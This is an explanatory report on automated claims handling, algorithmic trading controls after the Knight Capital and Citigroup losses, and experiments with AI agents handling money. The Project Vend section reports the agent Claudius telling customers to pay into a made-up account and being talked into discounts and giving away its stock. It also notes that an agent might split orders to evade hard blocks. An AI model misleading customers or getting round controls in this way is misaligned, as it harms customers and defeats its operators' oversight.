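The American insurer Lemonade built its business around automatic settlement. Customers report losses to a claims bot called AI Jim. In its company description, Lemonade (2026) says it processes claims "instantly", but gives no rate of automation. *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, a study by the software vendor Dimension Labs, reports that AI Jim takes 96% of first reports and that about 55% of claims go through with no human involved, attributing both figures to Lemonade's disclosures. The 96% covers only intake,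 and the 55% is a share of the number of claims, not of the money paid. If automated claims averaged $200 and the rest $3,000, automated claims would account for only about 8% of the total paid.

Lemonade has also described the bot's authority in different ways. In its 2020 stock-market prospectus, the company said that AI Jim resolved about a third of claims alone, by paying or declining them. In 2021, after public criticism, it said that it never let AI reject claims. Both statements could be true if fixed rules declined the claims, for example by rejecting any loss smaller than the policy's excess (the part the customer pays). A customer would see no difference between a refusal by fixed rules and one by AI. Dimension Labs found that customers with routine claims wrote enthusiastic reviews, and that complaints clustered around disputed claims and failed attempts to reach a person. Reviewers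 are not a random sample of customers, but speed in easy cases doesn't show how well the company handles hard ones.

### Ending care early: the nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. Patients often go from hospital to a nursing facility, where stays are expensive. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long such a stay should last and gives a discharge date. It does this by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients.

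In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle, was still having physical therapy when UnitedHealth ended his coverage after about three weeks, in July 2022. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Glennette Kell won an appeal to an outside reviewer, but she had received a second refusal the day before that decision. The reviewer later upheld a further refusal.

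The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff could have extended one patient's stay, but only by shortening another's. Either way, staff held to such a target would have little freedom to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth disputes the whole account, and a naviHealth spokesperson said the tool was not used for coverage decisions, as The Hospitalist reports.

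No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law displaces them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who made them rather than on whether the tool was accurate.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works, whether anyone designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth can withhold the data, rules and source code. The magistrate judge did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The trial could therefore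 establish who ended patients' care without anyone measuring how accurate the predictions were.

The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is probably the strongest public evidence of a change, but it doesn't show whether the tool or the other changes that came with naviHealth caused the increase, or that the additional refusals were wrong.

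In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) also set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates have probably slipped. On 1 September the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

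### Testing the 90% error rate

The lawsuit is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of refusals that patients got reversed on appeal. They put that share at over 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but haven't yet proved. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That number comes from a study by the health research group KFF of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare.

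If both numbers were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 would succeed. If every successful appeal exposes an error and every failed one confirms a correct refusal, the insurer made at least 18 errors, or 0.18% of its refusals. If it also wrongly refused all 9,980 people who did not appeal, it made 9,998 errors, or 99.98%. Judging from the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere in between, depending on who chooses to appeal.

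| Wrong refusals out of 10,000 | Share of the wrongly refused who appeal | Share of the correctly refused who appeal | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 3.6% | 0.02% | 20 | 18 |
| 6,000 (60%) | 0.3% | 0.05% | 20 | 18 |

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate among appealed refusals higher than the error rate among all refusals. But the frailest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to appeal, which could narrow the gap.

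Figures for Medicare Advantage itself narrow the range a little. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and over 80% of those appeals succeeded, which makes at least 307,000 reversals, or nearly one refusal in ten. These figures cover every insurer and every kind of care, so the reversals cannot be attributed to nH Predict.

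A reversal also does not always mean that the original refusal was wrong. The patient may have sent in records that the insurer lacked the first time, or may have got worse since. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually does not contest appeals that reach a judge. If so, some refusals were reversed because the company chose not to defend them, and those reversals are weak evidence about the original decision. Even a true error rate for refusals would measure the tool and the staff together, and would leave out every case in which they approved the care.

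Blind review of a random sample would give an estimate of how often refusals are wrong. The insurer, or preferably an outside body, could draw 400 refusals at random and mix them with approved cases. Clinicians would judge each case on the records available at the time, without seeing the tool's estimate or the original decision. If they found 60 of the 400 refusals wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Clinicians often disagree about how long someone needs care, so two should judge each case separately, and the insurer should report how often they differ. Reviewing the approved cases would show how often the insurer paid for too much care.

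To isolate the tool's effect, the insurer could hide the tool's estimate from a random half of the staff, then compare the two groups' refusals and how many of their patients later returned to hospital. The car lender's lottery used the same idea. Four hundred reviews, at an hour each for two clinicians, would take 800 hours. That is very little work for a company of UnitedHealth's size, and it would be far more informative than years of argument over appeals.

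### PxDx and the doctor's signature

Cigna's PxDx system raises a different problem, because a doctor did sign the refusals. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims when the two do not match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's doctors of using it to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. Potter cites the complaint's figure of about one claim a second.

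Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions broke the law. Matching codes against a list is much simpler than what most people mean by AI, but the list still determined the outcome if the doctors only signed what it produced. Cigna's better argument is that the process takes place after treatment, so the patient faces a bill but has already had the care. For a routine test that no listed diagnosis could justify, a doctor who read the file for five minutes might well reach the same decision.

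A federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, narrowed the case in 2025. He accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls the ruling a partial summary judgment, which would mean that the judge had weighed the evidence on those claims. Cigna's own filing describes the claims as dismissed, which usually happens earlier. Patients can easily lack standing for such a claim, because they see the refusal but not the process behind it. An insurer could fix this by recording which system produced each refusal and telling the customer.

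By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties had agreed to share depositions of Cigna's witnesses with a second class action in Connecticut. An April timetable gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose class certification. The court had still made no finding on whether the doctors' review was adequate.

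### Letting machines approve and people refuse

One simple rule would be to let the machine approve claims and make a person responsible for every refusal. This has much in its favour. A wrongly paid A$400 claim costs the insurer A$400, which it can spread over all its customers. A wrong refusal can cause harm that a later payment cannot reverse. Carol Clemens, another plaintiff against UnitedHealth, went home when her coverage ended, fell a few days later and suffered a brain haemorrhage, according to the complaint. Insurers also have a financial reason to look for wrong payments but very little reason to look for wrong refusals.

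This last point depends on whose money the insurer is spending. Many large American employers fund their own health plans and pay an insurer to handle the claims. Kraft Heinz (2023) sued one such insurer, Aetna, saying that its plans lacked the expertise to evaluate claims and had delegated the job. Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023) reports the allegation that Aetna approved improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, through an automatic process with no human review. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kraft Heinz and five other employers accused UnitedHealth of routinely paying false and inflated claims with their money while keeping undisclosed fees.

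UnitedHealth is accused of refusing too many claims when it keeps the savings, and of paying too much when an employer bears the cost. Software's role in the alleged overpayments is unclear. Still, an insurer has less reason to restrain software that approves claims too readily when the employer is paying, so the employer should set the payment limits and audit the results itself.

Fraud is the most obvious risk of automatic approval. Once people learn that a machine pays claims below A$500 without a human check, some will claim A$490 for spoiled food when their fridge was empty. They may do it repeatedly and with invented photographs. Like a bank that lets software lend, the insurer therefore needs to cap total payments per household and per storm, as well as the size of each claim. It could also compare the number of claims from a street with the number of homes that lost power, and hand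 the remaining claims to people if the number of claims is implausibly high. Checking a random sample of approved claims would reveal new kinds of fraud that the system cannot yet detect.

Delay is harder to deal with. Suppose a storm brings 10,000 claims and the machine approves 8,000 in minutes. The other 2,000 go to ten staff who can each decide 20 a day, so the last customer waits ten working days. Many of those customers will be honest people with unusual claims. The wait is an annoyance if the claim is for spoiled food, but it can amount to a refusal for someone waiting to enter a rehabilitation unit. A workable rule therefore needs a deadline for the decision and a default outcome if the insurer misses it. For ongoing care, the safest default is to keep paying until a person has decided, even though the insurer will pay for some days of unnecessary care.

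The way cases reach staff may also bias them. If they see only claims that the machine declined to approve, they will learn to expect a refusal, and automation bias could lead them to defer to the machine and refuse claims too readily. The insurer could test for this by planting claims that the machine would have approved, much as a bank can plant files with known errors.

The rule's biggest weakness is that many approvals contain a refusal. A machine that pays A$200 on a A$450 claim has refused A$250, and one that approves 17 days of care has refused the eighteenth, even if it never issues a denial. If only explicit denials counted as refusals, nH Predict would pass as a machine that only approves. The rule works only if the machine may do nothing except grant what the customer or doctor asked for, and if any reduction, early ending or missed deadline counts as a refusal. A person who refuses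 must then have time to read the file and be free to disagree. The lawsuits allege that Cigna's doctors didn't have enough time and that UnitedHealth's staff weren't free to disagree.

### Rules for insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes close to making this rule law for health insurers. They may use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The law therefore also applies when a machine approves 17 days of care after the doctor asked for 30. The tool must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. An insurer would break that requirement if it decided a case solely on an estimate drawn from six million other patients.

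SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the professional's review, so a doctor who spent one second on each refusal might still satisfy its wording. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 addresses this more directly by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To check compliance, regulators would still need records of how long the reviews took and how often directors disagreed with the software.

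State laws like these would not have protected Gene Lokken, because federal rules govern coverage under Medicare Advantage. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care. An insurer can comply by having a person look at the file and then adopt the prediction, so it still matters how closely that person looks.

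State regulators, acting through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), have taken a broader approach that covers every kind of insurance. The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted, states that existing laws on unfair claims handling apply whatever technology an insurer uses. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for holding senior management accountable for AI, testing systems for errors and bias, and checking outside suppliers. The bulletin does not require a person to make the decision to refuse a claim, but it says controls should be stricter where a wrong decision would do customers more harm.

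An insurer's written programme can look good even when its decisions are poor, and the NAIC has since developed an evaluation tool to help examiners look beyond the programme. Insurers fill in questionnaires about how many AI systems they use and for what, how they govern them, how the high-risk ones work and what data they take in. About a dozen states began piloting the tool in 2026. Examiners could at least use the answers to find out which insurers let software refuse claims, and then ask for a random sample of the files.

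Europe's insurance regulator, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not most claims handling, which the opinion therefore covers. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to a system's risk, considering how many customers it affects and how autonomously it works. It also expects them to keep records, explain outcomes, provide human oversight and give customers a way to complain. The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law and creates no new duties. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it doesn't require insurers to publish how many of their refusals were wrong, so outsiders will often still have only appeals as evidence.

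## Knight Capital's trading loss and the limits placed on automated trading

A trading firm can usually see a costly mistake in its accounts within minutes, whereas an insurer may never learn how many of its refusals were wrong. Trading firms were also among the first financial companies to let software commit large sums without human approval, because their programs place orders too quickly for a person to check each one. They rely on limits instead. Expensive failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show fairly clearly which limits work.

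### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the router's failure and published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

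The trouble began with Power Peg, a function in SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it from sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which after that would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

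In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS to handle small investors' orders under a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete in the same update. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so the setting still activated Power Peg there. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

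From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

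Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and the setting then activated Power Peg on those as well.

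Knight used conventional software that followed fixed instructions, not AI that could learn or plan. An AI agent would depend on similar servers, settings and updates, so a bank that adopts one takes on these risks as well as any that come from the model. Knight had run its SMARS router normally for years, and the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but Knight learned nothing from this about a function that nobody had switched on since 2003.

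Knight had also received a more direct warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a disaster-recovery test to quote real prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

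### A simple bound on the loss

Suppose a system makes *r* decisions a minute, a wrong decision costs at most *c*, and it takes *t* minutes to notice a fault and stop the system. Even if every decision is wrong, the loss cannot exceed *r* × *c* × *t*.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) used the same reasoning almost two years before Knight's failure. It imagined a faulty program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to notice, the program would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. (This is the value of the orders, and the loss would normally be much smaller.)

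Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute and lost an average of $115 on each, or roughly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so limiting the size of each order would not have helped, but limiting the total value of its positions would have. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At their average growth of nearly $150 million a minute, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which would have been $140,000 on positions of $2 million.

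The same calculation works for an AI agent that grants small credit lines. Such an agent might approve 20 lines a minute, each for up to £5,000, and a fault that appears in the evening might go unnoticed for 12 hours.

| Setting | Lines per minute | Largest line | Minutes until stopped | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | £5,000 | 720 | £72 million |
| Lower value limit | 20 | £1,000 | 720 | £14.4 million |
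| Lower rate limit | 2 | £5,000 | 720 | £7.2 million |
| Faster detection | 20 | £5,000 | 60 | £6 million |
| All three changes | 2 | £1,000 | 60 | £120,000 |

The effects of the changes multiply, so together they cut the largest possible loss by a factor of 600. But the value limit sends a customer who needs £3,000 to a loan officer, the rate limit creates queues on busy days, and faster detection requires the bank to pay someone to respond to alerts at night. The value and rate limits are more dependable than faster detection because the bank sets them in advance, whereas the time it takes to stop a system depends on what tired or confused people do in an emergency.

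A cap on the total credit an AI agent can grant limits the bank's loss even if nobody is watching. If the agent normally grants about £300,000 overnight, the bank could make it stop at £400,000 and wait for a person to restart it. The bank could then lose at most £400,000 before someone checks.

The cap has to work even when the agent malfunctions. Power Peg's counter was also a cap, and Knight accidentally disabled it while changing the program. A bank should therefore enforce the cap in a separate system that the agent cannot alter, and test it after every update. Everything the customer already owes should also count toward the value limit, as it does toward a loan officer's limit.

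### Rules in the United States and Europe

American brokers had to limit their automated trading even before Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls directly, so it cannot rely on a customer's assurance that it has checked its own orders.

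A broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error, and that the chief executive and eight senior employees who had signed supporting certificates believed the controls were adequate.

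The reviews behind the certification matter more than its wording. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Certification makes it clear who answers for the controls and may encourage a chief executive to ask harder questions, but it cannot make up for a review that leaves out the most dangerous system. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

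The main European standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), goes into much more detail, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from its live systems and set limits on the price, value and number of orders. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch and any substantial update. The firm must also record who made each material change to the software and who approved it. At Knight, this rule would at least have made the technician and a second person responsible for the update by name. Every year the firm must validate its systems and check that they can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

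The European rules also require a kill switch, which lets people halt or restrict a running system. A trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, because otherwise it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one program. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions in their account came from.

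However, cancelling unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight unless the firm had also stopped SMARS from sending new ones. A more relevant European requirement is that firms limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it. This would probably have stopped Power Peg even if nobody understood the fault. Staff must also receive alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event, though these help only if someone acts on them.

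These rules cost fairly little compared with the losses they address. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* summarises SEC estimates that about 500 American brokers spend a total of $46 million a year on complying with the market access rule. Knight alone lost ten times that in 45 minutes. The estimates may leave out some of the cost of building the controls and of blocking good orders.

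Firms do not always follow these rules well. In 2025 the FCA reviewed how a sample of firms that trade with their own money complied with the European standard. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that governance had improved but the FCA still found outdated policies, poor documentation and inconsistent oversight by compliance staff. Knight's documents had similar problems in 2012.

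### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the one for the order's value. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value before going ahead, but a data feed had failed and the system used a default price of −1. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

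Citigroup had two kinds of automatic limit. A trader could not override a hard block, but could dismiss a soft block after seeing a warning. The order triggered 711 warnings in one pop-up box, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once.

| Control | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 711 warnings in a pop-up | Nothing beyond the hard blocks | $444 billion |
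| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final box showing the total value | Nothing; the trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
| Rejections for missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute. The loss could have been far larger, but the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day and had completed less than 1% of the $189 billion order it received. The algorithm was designed to get a good price, but it also limited how fast the shares were sold.

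The team that usually monitored trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

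Knight's staff ignored emails that were not designed as warnings, and Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings that were badly designed. In both cases the information was available in time to prevent or limit the loss, but an automatic block would have been more reliable than relying on staff to act. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole order.

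Other limits were too loose. The hard block on each stock allowed orders of up to $2 billion, and Citigroup cut this to $250 million within days of the mistake. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it again until after the mistake two years later.

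The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were weak. It also criticised the bank for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. An AI agent that reads documents in one system and releases money in another would need to be tested across both.

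Hard blocks can miss errors because they must leave room for legitimate business. Citigroup's new London limit on the total value of an order was $4 billion, about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a typing error that multiplied the order by ten would have passed. A tighter limit might have stopped genuine trades, since the client's request that morning totalled more than $1 billion. Comparing each order with the request behind it would catch smaller mistakes. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a similar check between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. A bank could likewise compare the credit its agent grants with what customers applied for.

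In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) issued a non-binding briefing for national supervisors, which the Dutch regulator AFM has posted. The briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. It suggests making traders re-enter an order's details before they can dismiss a soft block, which might well have exposed the Citigroup error. It also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces, a workaround that an AI agent with a target to meet might find on its own.

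The briefing also warns that small adjustments to an AI trading system can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A single small change can have the same effect, as the change to Knight's counter did.

### Where loans and claims differ

Limits on price and size work well in trading partly because large errors are easy to spot. No trader at Citigroup could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares in a morning. But a £1,000 credit line for someone who will default looks much like one for someone who will repay, so a value limit that allows one also allows the other.

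The bank may also take far longer to notice. Suppose the invented credit agent has all three tighter settings, but one in every 20 of its approvals is a mistake. If the bank finds out only when defaults rise a year later, the agent could by then have granted about a million credit lines, including some 52,600 bad ones. The bank could lose up to £53 million on those, compared with £6,000 if it had noticed within an hour. A cap on the total would still limit the loss, but the bank would have to apply it to all the loans whose outcomes it doesn't yet know, not just to one night's lending. It could raise the cap as those loans matured. Missed first payments would be an earlier but imperfect sign of bad loans.

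A trading firm can also close a position it does not want and work out how much it lost. Doing so was expensive for Knight and Citigroup, and it did not help other investors who had traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading. By contrast, a bank can cancel the unused part of a credit line, but it has to wait for the borrower to repay the rest.

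Firms outside trading also need to plan for what happens after they use a kill switch. The European rules require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing their open orders and positions. If an insurer halts an AI agent that approves nursing care, patients may lose their cover while they wait for a decision. Continuing existing care until a person decides would protect them, but the insurer also needs enough trained staff to take over the cases.

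## Experiments that let AI agents manage money

Knight Capital's router did one narrow job, but since 2025 researchers and AI companies have tested how agents built on general-purpose language models manage money. The tests range from a few questions about a bank's payments to a shop with a three-year lease and human staff. None of the tests put a bank's money at risk, but they are closer than credit scores or claims software to the wider authority that banks are considering.

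### Deciding which payments to make

Banks send each other large payments through systems such as Britain's CHAPS, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank needs money in its central bank account to make these payments, and it ties up collateral to get that money. Its cash managers decide how much to set aside in the morning and which payments to send first. An urgent payment may have to wait if they send too much too early, but ordinary payments are late if they hold back.

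In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make these decisions. Each prompt described the bank's position in a few sentences, without explaining the payment system's rules. They ran each prompt ten times in separate sessions.

| Decision | Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
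|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments | $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may come next | Hold both | 10 of 10 |
| Money expected | $10 available; payments of $1 and $2 waiting; 90% chance of receiving $2 now; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Opening balance | Money set aside costs 1.5%; $5 due first, then a 90% chance of an urgent $10; $5 is 99% likely to come in each time | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

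The last column measures consistency, and an agent can be consistently wrong. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that sending only the $1 payment was not fully optimal. That leaves the bank with $9, while sending the $2 payment instead leaves $8. In either case, the bank needs the incoming $2 to make the urgent payment and has a 5% chance of falling short, but sending the $2 payment settles twice as much.

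Setting aside $5 was the cheapest choice with the opening balance, but the model badly underestimated the chance of having to borrow. It put the chance at 0.045% because it assumed the bank would have to borrow only if both incoming payments failed. In fact, the bank runs short if the urgent payment falls due and either incoming payment fails. The chance of that is about 1.8%, or 40 times the model's estimate. The error was harmless because a shortfall in this example costs only about 25 cents. If a shortfall had cost $5, the bank should have set aside $10, and the model's estimate would not have shown this.

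Aldasoro and Desai also varied the chance of the urgent payment in the small-payments question. The model held both payments in all ten runs when the chance was 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. They treat this as evidence of stable caution, but the right answer should depend on the odds. Let *d* be the cost of delaying an ordinary dollar, *D* the cost of delaying an urgent one, and *p* the chance that the urgent payment arises. Holding the small payments costs 2*d*, and sending them has an expected cost of 10*pD*, so holding makes sense only if *D* / *d* is above 1 / (5*p*). At a 50% chance, almost any urgent payment justifies the wait. At 0.5%, an urgent dollar has to be more than 40 times as costly to delay as an ordinary one, and at 0.1%, more than 200 times. The prompt gave no costs, so the model's answer wasn't necessarily wrong, but a bank whose agent held up customers' payments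 for a one-in-a-thousand risk would get a lot of complaints.

Ten runs are also a very small sample. If an agent gives the same answer in all ten, the 95% confidence limit still allows for a different answer up to about a quarter of the time.

In a further test, a newer ChatGPT agent filled in an online questionnaire by itself. It tended to ask for human help with cases such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. This is encouraging, but the form listed verifying and flagging among the possible answers, and an agent handling a real payment queue would have no such reminder that it could ask. According to the paper's abstract, the agent "closely replicates" prudent practice. In the later journal version, Aldasoro and Desai ask only whether such models can "assist with" the work, which fits the evidence better.

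### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, which staff named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a shop run by an AI agent called Claudius lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of them to sell at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic staff talked it into handing out discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all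 its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic blamed a lack of business tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made the model too willing to grant requests. That willingness would be a bigger problem for a bank, because borrowers often ask for better terms and some of them lie.

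Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on the newer Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, keep customer records and use a web browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But it still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The profits were therefore the joint result of an agent and a person, as they would be if a loan officer corrected an agent's drafts.

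Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all of the revenue rather than part of it. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. A bank that stopped an agent from cutting interest rates would also need to watch fee waivers and payment holidays.

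The supervising agent ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The second agent's approval gave the shop little extra protection. A bank that used one copy of a model to approve another's loans could have the same problem, though its fixed rules would catch some of the errors.

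The results also improved partly because customers tested the agent less. Anthropic notes that staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and that they tried to trick it less often as an AI-run shop came to seem normal. Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts. Anthropic had learned little from months of internal use about what motivated strangers could make the agent do.

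### Andon Market and Project Deal

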